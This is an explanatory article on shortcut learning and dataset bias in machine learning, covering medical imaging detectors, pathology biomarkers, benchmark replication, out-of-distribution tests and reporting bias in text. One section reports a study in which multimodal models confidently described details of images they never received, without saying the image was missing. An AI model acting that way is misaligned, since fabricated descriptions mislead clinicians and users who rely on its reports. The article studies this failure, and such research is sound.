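Early in the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors from whatever images they could find. They typically took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with over 112,000 images from the NIH. Their second took both kinds from Spain's Valencia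 region, but the negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

The networks did very well on new images from their own dataset. But those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other dataset, which surprised the researchers because they had expected images from one region to contain fewer shortcuts.

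They considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the two datasets defined a case differently. Figures in papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

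Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the networks often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues edited images to test whether these regions mattered. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied its odds by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. Randomly swapping or moving patches of the same size had much less effect.

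External testing does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays entered the body from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at old ones. If either cue is related to COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured the half that disappeared in external testing, but inferred the claim about the rest from the cues that were available. They also found that networks can learn real changes in the lungs. Averages over an external hospital can hide failures too, a problem that OODSelect, described in the next section, addresses.

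Last-layer retraining and group DRO would not help with the first dataset, because it has no positive NIH images, on which the shortcut would fail. DeGrave and colleagues also rule out methods that force a network to ignore the source of an image, since in this dataset that would mean ignoring the disease too.

Better data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that are each built to detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains its shortcut. The detectives found both of these shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

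### How much an X-ray contains

Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. Nothing in a knee could show this directly, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that the bean predictions were moderately accurate and came with heat maps of the regions supposedly responsible. The networks probably relied on clues in the X-ray to sex, age, body size and the clinic that took it, since people who differ in these also differ in what they eat and drink. Moderate accuracy in predicting a disease is therefore weak evidence that the disease is visible in the image.

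Masking part of an image is a more direct test for shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* compares networks trained on medical images with different regions masked. On chest X-rays, the networks could rely on regions irrelevant to the disease, which is strong evidence of shortcuts. On retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, accuracy under masking showed no sign of a shortcut. Masking, like heat maps, can't rule one out, because a network may use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye.

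Demographic traits are a shortcut of this kind because they are spread over the whole body. *RoentMod* notes that models can estimate age, sex and body size accurately from chest X-rays, and that their predictions become biased where a disease is linked to those traits. For example, an enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a model that relies on age will tend to miss it in the young and report it too often in the old.

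Developers can train a model to make errors at similar rates across groups, or to remove demographic information from its representation. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang and colleagues tested whether these corrections still work at new hospitals, using chest X-rays from several countries and images of skin and eyes. The corrections largely closed the gaps in error rates between groups on data like the training data. At new hospitals this improvement often disappeared, and the model that had been fairest on the original data was often no longer the fairest. Models whose representations contained less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals.

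This would be expected if the correction depends on how a trait and a disease are related at one hospital. A model can balance its errors between old and young patients by offsetting one bias against another, but the offset will be the wrong size at a hospital where age and disease are related differently. The problem should be smaller for a model that encodes little about age, because it has less bias to offset.

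### Tumor slides and mutations that occur together

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue, which are often scanned as very large images. The choice of drug may also depend on biomarkers, such as a gene mutation, which require separate laboratory tests. Many groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the stained slide alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 such studies, concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information that models can extract.

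Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined what this information is. Their 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering covers 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They explain many of the tests in their replies to the referees, printed in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

The main example is BRAF, a gene mutated in some colorectal cancers. Another biomarker, microsatellite instability (MSI), is a buildup of errors in short repeated stretches of the tumor's DNA. Colorectal tumors with MSI often have a BRAF mutation, and tumors without MSI rarely do. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore learn what MSI looks like instead.

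A hypothetical example shows how well this can work. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumors have MSI, and that a BRAF mutation occurs in 60 of those and in 40 of the other 850. A network that recognizes MSI perfectly, and nothing else, gives a high score to 60 of the 100 tumors with the mutation and to 90 of the 900 without it, so its AUC for BRAF is 0.75. But it gives the same score to every tumor with MSI, and the same lower score to every tumor without it, so within each group its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

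Stratified evaluation tests a model separately within groups that share the same value of a suspected cue, so the model cannot use the cue to tell patients in a group apart. Dawood and colleagues identified pairs of biomarkers that occurred together, or excluded each other, more often than chance would explain. They then measured how well each model predicted one biomarker among patients with the same status on the other. The AUC for MSI dropped substantially among patients with the same BRAF status, and the AUC for BRAF showed a similar pattern. Confusing the two biomarkers matters for treatment because patients with MSI tend to respond to drugs that remove restraints on the immune system, whereas a BRAF mutation requires drugs that block the mutated protein's signals.

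They did the same with tumor grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. The following AUCs are for two models that predict mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. One model predicts a single biomarker and the other predicts many at once. Both use features from TITAN, a large network pretrained on about 330,000 slides. The researchers developed the models on slides from TCGA, an American tumor collection, and tested them on slides from another collection, CPTAC.

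| Model and data | All tumors | High-grade tumors only |
|---|---|---|
| One biomarker, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Many biomarkers, TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| One biomarker, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Many biomarkers, CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The researchers added these models because a referee had asked whether the problem was specific to the two methods in the original manuscript. The problem was evidently not limited to those two. Another referee suspected that differences between populations explained the drops, so the researchers repeated the analysis on white breast cancer patients only. The AUC for the estrogen receptor still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in the lowest-grade tumors.

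One of the older models had an AUC for TP53 of 0.70 among high-grade tumors in TCGA but only 0.36 among those in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to the link between TP53 and high grade, which is stronger in TCGA. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned only grade would score about 0.5 among tumors of the same grade. To get 0.36, the model must have used something that varied within the high-grade group and whose relationship to TP53 was reversed in CPTAC, unless there were so few tumors that chance played a large part.

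A drop in performance does not always prove that a model relied on a shortcut. If a mutation itself makes cells look more abnormal, then grade is part of its visible effect, and comparing only tumors of the same grade removes some of the real signal along with the shortcut. Stratified evaluation measures how much performance remains when a cue is held constant, but whether the cue was a legitimate part of the signal depends on the biology. The evidence for a shortcut is more convincing for BRAF and MSI, because they are separate biomarkers with separate treatments.

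A comparison with grade alone avoids some of this difficulty. According to the University of Warwick's press release on the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models were just over 80% accurate on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for predictions from grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, so on those tasks the models added only about five percentage points to what a simple rule could achieve.

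Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models should not replace laboratory tests but could help decide which patients to test first. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, also describes models that did worse on patients from elsewhere. It adds that laboratories measure the same biomarker in different ways, and that these methods sometimes disagree for biological reasons, so a few of the models' apparent errors may come from the labels.

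### Answers about images that were never there

Systems that accept both text and images can also ignore the image and answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to leading models of 2025 without any pictures. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing. The paper calls such a description a mirage. When asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported clear lungs and a normal heart. Gemini-3-Pro reported a large stroke in a nonexistent brain scan.

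The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without attaching an image. Its mirages, or descriptions of images it had not received, were mostly of disease, and heart attacks and skin cancers were among the common answers. The prompt stated that one image was attached, as an automated system's prompt might after a failed upload. Ordinary chat interfaces produced fewer mirages unless the prompt also mentioned an attachment.

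A second experiment used benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six visual benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The models' mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80%, and the medical benchmarks had the highest scores.

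These figures overstate the problem somewhat because they don't correct for lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, guessing would be right half the time, so a model with 70% accuracy that depended entirely on the images would still have a mirage score of 71%. On MicroVQA, which has questions about microscope images with up to five possible answers, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, also a mirage score of 71%. If guessing gets 20%, the model kept 23.8 of its 41.5 points above chance without images, or 57%.

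Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark on chest X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on questions from the same benchmark. Still, its score shows that the wording of the questions and answer options reveals a lot about the correct answers, so a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

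Benchmark designers try to remove questions that a model can answer without the image, usually by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when they left the image out without telling it, so the usual check misses some of these questions. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present, but acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. Their instruction to guess also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

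Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without its image. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. If three models picked at random among five answers, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean discards many good questions by luck. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong without the image, including those whose wording is misleading. This is selection on the outcome, as in the clinic that records only the sick, and it can push accuracy below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks they cleaned.

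The paper doesn't claim that the models never use images, and its data show that images help. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them. That difference is better evidence of visual ability than the 68.8% alone.

### Auditing a dataset before training

Most of these tests need a trained model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure that looks for likely shortcuts in a dataset before a model is trained on it. For each recorded attribute, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex, it measures utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute needs both to be a dangerous shortcut, because a network can't use a cue it can't detect and gains nothing from one unrelated to the label. G-AUDIT plots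 the attributes on these two scales and ranks them by risk.

The standard measure of what an attribute A reveals about a label Y is their mutual information,

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) log₂ [ p(a, y) / (p(a) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero if A and Y are independent. For the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, the pneumonia label has an uncertainty of 0.48 bits, and knowing the hospital removes 0.15 bits, almost a third. A network can detect the hospital with more than 99.9% accuracy. An audit of this kind would therefore have flagged the hospital as a serious risk before anyone trained a pneumonia model. In the set with 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, detectability would be just as high but utility would be zero, and the network trained on that set was the one that did equally well in Indiana.

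*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, tested it by adding artificial marks to medical images and varying how strongly the marks were linked to the label. Across hundreds of models trained on these images, the audit reliably identified the marks that biased the models, including some that were nearly imperceptible.

The definitions also limit the method. An audit of recorded attributes misses any that nobody recorded. Zech and colleagues learned about the reversed colors in the emergency department's images only by looking through the images, and a table of patient data would not have contained that fact. The two scores also cannot predict how much a particular network will rely on an attribute, since that depends on the training procedure too, as the learning-rate experiments with pairs of digits showed. Utility is high for both harmful shortcuts and genuine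 risk factors. Age would rank high in almost any dataset on heart disease, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether that is a problem.

### When a correlated cue is evidence

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical representations, defines shortcuts as non-causal signals that are irrelevant to the task and unstable when conditions change. Many medical cues do not fit all parts of this definition. At Mount Sinai, most X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Being scanned this way does not cause pneumonia, but it is some evidence of how ill the patient is, and a doctor would take it into account too.

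Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, so the odds of pneumonia were 1.43 times as high on the wards. A network that recognizes a ward image can raise its estimated odds by that factor and be well calibrated. But the doctor may already have allowed for the patient being on a ward. A doctor who then treats the network's output as independent evidence from the lungs counts the ward twice. Such a cue is safer as a separate input that the doctor can see than hidden in the image score.

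Whether a cue is good enough also depends on the decision it informs. MSI is good evidence of a BRAF mutation for choosing which tumors to send for genetic testing, but poor evidence for choosing a drug, because that choice depends on identifying the tumors that have one biomarker without the other.

A cue can also be reliable at every hospital yet useless for diagnosing untreated patients. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes are often visible in the NIH images labeled as pneumothorax. A network that learns to recognize the tubes may do well at any hospital, since all hospitals use them, but it would fail on a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube. External validation could miss this failure, but stratified evaluation on images without tubes would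 reveal it.

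## Photograph collections that do not match the world's objects

A hospital can usually find out which scanner took a picture and why, but photographs from the web come with no such record. ImageNet, on which researchers pretrained many of the networks in the Waterbirds tests, began as a list of nouns. Its makers typed each noun into image search engines and paid online workers to check that the results showed the object. The best-known part has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

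Each step favored some photographs over others. People with cameras and fast connections upload more pictures. They tend to photograph chairs upright, from the front and indoors, and workers most readily approve pictures of objects they recognize at a glance. A photograph of an overturned chair in a yard was therefore much less likely to enter the data, even if such chairs are common.

The skew is also geographic. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 3% from China and India together. For *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, De Vries, Misra and colleagues (2019) ran commercial recognition services on photographs of household items from homes around the world. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month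 than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Some objects looked different, and one service labeled a bar of soap in Nepal as food. Others were in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

### Testing on new photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original test set, although the classes and the kind of source were the same.

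Much of that drop came from the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old images using selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its class. With only a few workers per image, this share is a noisy estimate, and some images looked clearer than they were by chance. The new set included too many of these, which made it harder than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) calculated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained after correcting for this.

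ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published in 2019, was designed to remove the effect of photographers' habits. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions about the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the networks of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

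Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, studied which images cause accuracy to drop on newer collections. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and three newer collections with the same classes. Networks that were 83% accurate on the original test images were 71%, 69% and 57% accurate on the others. For each image, the researchers averaged the class probabilities from an ensemble of networks and measured how evenly the average was spread over the classes. They repeated this measurement throughout training and called the mean of the results the image's confusion score.

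Most of the lost accuracy came from images with high scores, which were more common in the newer collections. These images included gray pictures, unusual backgrounds and airplanes with no wings or tail visible. The networks also made mistakes on images with low scores, but they tended to give the same wrong answer. For example, they could mistake an airplane over the sea for a ship.

### Accuracy on the line

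Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracies on the two sets against each other, and for many kinds of shift the points fell close to a rising straight line. The line appears on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

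A mixture of easy and hard images is enough to produce such a pattern. Suppose every model gets all the easy images right, and hard images make up 20% of the old test set and 50% of the new one. A model that gets 40% of the hard images right scores 88% on the old set and 70% on the new one. A model that gets 60% of them right scores 92% and 80%. Both models score lower on the new set, but each point gained on the old set corresponds to a gain of 2.5 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues had also found on ImageNetV2 that gains on the old test set went with larger gains on the new one.

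If accuracy on new data rises along the same line with accuracy on familiar data for all models, developers need no special methods for robustness. They can choose the model with the best accuracy on familiar data and expect it to be the best on new data too. A model that relied more on shortcuts should do better on familiar data and worse on new data, so the absence of such models suggested that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice. In a later large study, Wenzel and colleagues found less regular patterns on some datasets but still reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

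Teney, Oh and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) that the earlier studies missed the trade-off because of the models they sampled. Their main test used Camelyon17, a set of lymph node images in which the task is to recognize tumor tissue in images from a hospital absent from the training data. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers.

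For nearly every pretrained network, the classifiers with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied very little, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. The accuracies of these classifiers covered a much wider range. In many of the plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones, then declined.

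When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, accuracy on new images no longer declined as accuracy on familiar images rose. The points formed a vertical line, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the training epoch with the best accuracy on familiar images was often a poor choice for new ones.

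This is consistent with the rising line for very different models, since a good network will usually beat a bad one at both hospitals. Teney and colleagues found the trade-off among versions of a good network that all do well on familiar data, which are the versions a developer must choose among after settling on a network.

### Searching for images on which better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the trade-off within the test data. Even if the better models score higher on a new dataset as a whole, they may score lower on a large part of it. Their method, OODSelect, works without labels for hospitals, backgrounds or any other suspected shortcut.

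They first train hundreds or thousands of models of many designs on the familiar data and record each model's accuracy there. Then they run every model on every example from the new setting and note whether the answer is right. Each example j gets a number s_j between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to the subset. The program adjusts these numbers to minimize

corr(A_old, A_new(s)) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²,

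where A_old holds the models' accuracies on familiar data and A_new(s) their accuracies on the chosen examples, both on the probit scale. The correlation is +1 if the points lie on a rising line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. The second term keeps the subset close to the intended size S. Salaudeen and colleagues repeat the search for many sizes, and suggest using the largest subset whose correlation is −0.3 or lower.

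| Data and task | Examples from the new setting | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormal finding, or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5: tumor tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS: five kinds of everyday object | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4: tumor tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
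| Terra Incognita: ten kinds of animal | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS: seven kinds of object, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Terra Incognita consists of pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. The models trained on pictures from three locations, and the new data came from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all the new images but −0.77 over a subset of 1,000. Images outside the subset, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, resembled the training data. The subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

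### Could the selection create the effect?

Choosing test images by looking at the models' answers can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 new images right and model B gets 70. Both are right on 60 images, only A on 20, only B on 10 and neither on the last 10. If someone removes the 20 images that only A got right, A is right on 60 of the remaining 80 (75%) and B on 70 (87.5%). The cleaned medical benchmarks in the previous section had the same weakness.

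Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models. They choose the subset using 60% of the models, tune the settings on another 20% and calculate the final correlations on the rest. If A had missed ten images by bad luck, other accurate models would not tend to miss the same ten. But the inverse relation persisted in the held-out models. On the chest X-rays, it also persisted when the held-out models belonged to different design families, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. So chance alone can't explain the effect, and there are images on which models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse.

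It is less certain that shortcuts are the reason, because wrong labels have the same effect. If a healthy chest is labeled diseased, the better models, including held-out ones, will more often answer "healthy" and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the images that models misclassify most often usually show a correlation near zero. But almost every model fails on those images, which leaves little variation to correlate, so the check could miss mislabeled images that weaker models still often get "right". It is hard to believe that 77% of the X-rays are mislabeled. Still, hospitals may use different thresholds for calling an X-ray abnormal, and a model that has learned one hospital's threshold precisely would lose accuracy at another.

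The size of a subset also doesn't show how much the better models lose on it. On the X-rays, the correlation over all images is 0.85. If a better model loses one point on the 55,000 selected images, it must gain more than 3.3 points on the other 16,433 to score higher overall. Small losses on the selected images and large gains on the rest would fit the reported correlations.

For Camelyon's hospital 5, the sign of the correlation depends on the measure used. For the subset of 60,000, the ordinary correlation is −0.62, but the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers, is +0.28. A few extreme models may therefore be responsible for the negative figure. On the chest X-rays, the comments and Terra Incognita, both measures are negative for the subsets in the table.

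In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This claim is stronger than the results in the table, because a correlation of −0.3 describes a weak tendency among many models and doesn't show that the best one becomes the worst. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the usual positive correlation is "often" an artifact of lumping different examples together, but in the published abstract they wrote more cautiously that it "can be" one.

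A subset is most useful if someone can recognize its members without running thousands of models. The researchers tested the subsets on held-out models but not on held-out images, so they did not test whether someone could pick out the problem cases among new patients. They do show that the subsets are not arbitrary. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, and the chest X-ray subset differs from the full set in sex, race and some conditions. For example, an abnormality of the membrane around the lungs is reported in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. For the photographs, the researchers used other models to generate descriptions of the subsets. Some were plausible, such as frost and motion blur for the camera traps, but one for the everyday objects in VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers don't consider these descriptions reliable.

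### More varied training data

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried models trained on images with text, without further training on the familiar data. The correlations on the selected subsets were strongly positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the "familiar" and "new" images were either both new to these models or both already seen on the web.

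ImageNet and its replications provide better evidence. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the image-text model CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes, so it needs no ImageNet training. CLIP and a standard ImageNet network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP scored higher on ImageNetV2, with 70.1% to the standard network's 64.3%, and on ObjectNet, with 72.3% to 32.6%. These results put CLIP far above the line for ImageNet models.

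CLIP's robustness could come from its captions, its training method, or the amount or variety of its data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models on the captioned photographs using CLIP's method. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same accuracy. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images were the main cause of its robustness, and that captions and the training method contributed little.

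CLIP's diverse training data may have helped simply because it included pictures much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the images most similar to the test sets from a large web collection, until the remaining images were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but remained strong overall, so near-duplicates can't be the whole explanation for CLIP's performance.

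Newer models no longer show the large drops in accuracy seen in 2019. By 2022, CoCa, an image-text model from Google, scored 86.3% on ImageNet, 80.7% on ImageNetV2 and 82.7% on ObjectNet without training on ImageNet's own images. But even a very large web collection contains few pictures of rare things.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested how models respond when a picture contradicts what is normally true of its subject. They used an image generator to add one leg to 91 animals, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and checked the images by hand. They then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models answered correctly 2.12% of the time.

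Six other tasks used altered logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids of symbols. Across all seven tasks, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers fit the usual version of the image, such as three stripes for an Adidas-like logo with four. The models answered every question correctly on a sample of unaltered images. These models were given a picture and gave an answer that was right for most pictures of its kind, whereas the models that described medical images had been given no image.

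Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of the models' vision encoders, which convert an image into numbers for the language model. The probe reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task, so the encoders' output still contained information about the extra legs. As on Waterbirds, the problem was mainly in how the models used this information.

Several results suggest that recognizing the subject leads models to give the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. When they wrote the subject's name on the image, accuracy fell by two to six points. Asking the models to check their answers helped only slightly. But some errors do not come from knowledge about the world. The grids of symbols were newly invented, yet more than half of the models' wrong answers on them were the number that would have fitted the surrounding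 pattern.

Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images made to differ in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Each question had four answer options.

| | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
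| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, but two smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), beat it on altered ones. Accuracy on normal images is a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones because a model can get the normal images right without counting.

On altered images, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual number. If the models were merely bad at counting, their errors would be spread over other numbers too. They had more trouble with missing parts than extra ones, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added. The errors on missing parts are more worrying because a real dog is far more likely to have three legs than five.

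Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the image. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. So did a warning that some images were altered and that the model should count only what was visible. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognize the subject from the picture alone. For the 14 open models, they also increased the weight given to the relevant part of the image, without adding any information. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but this is an upper estimate because they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

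They ran most of these tests with reasoning switched off, so the models answered without first working through the problem in writing. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points, but they did not try it with GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5. Vo and colleagues had found that longer reasoning helped the models of 2025 only until accuracy peaked at around 40%, but that o4-mini kept improving the longer it used tools to crop and enlarge the picture. It used these tools for only about 30% of the questions.

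## Language models and what people leave unwritten

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word of a text, or a word that they have hidden. The model can therefore learn about the world only from what people write down, and writers leave out much of what their readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how things are in the world and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text:

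| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| "my head" (or your, his, her) | 18,907,427 | "my gallbladder" (or your, his, her) | 17,419 |

According to official figures, the United States had 4,341,688 car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The web text mentioned car crashes 1,748,832 times and plane crashes 603,933 times, or about 0.4 mentions for each car crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries. But someone judging by mentions alone would think that planes crash about a third as often as cars.

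Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. So people write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil". What people write also depends on what interests them. A report on a forest fire will mention the people killed, however few, but probably not the chipmunks. People leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

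In the notation of the first section, S = 1 now means that someone wrote about a case, and p(S = 1 | x) is much higher for some cases than for others. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a language model's probabilities estimate how people write, and that they match the probabilities of events only if the training text reports events faithfully and in proportion to how often they happen. In Google's collection of digitized books, for example, "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana". If there are eight yellow bananas for every green one, writers must be about 35 times as likely to mention the color of a green banana as of a yellow one.

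Nobody knows how likely people are to mention each fact, so weighting can't correct for the facts they leave out. However, text often implies obvious facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for such sentences. A model that learns from whole sentences might learn the implied facts without a special search.

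### The colors of ordinary objects

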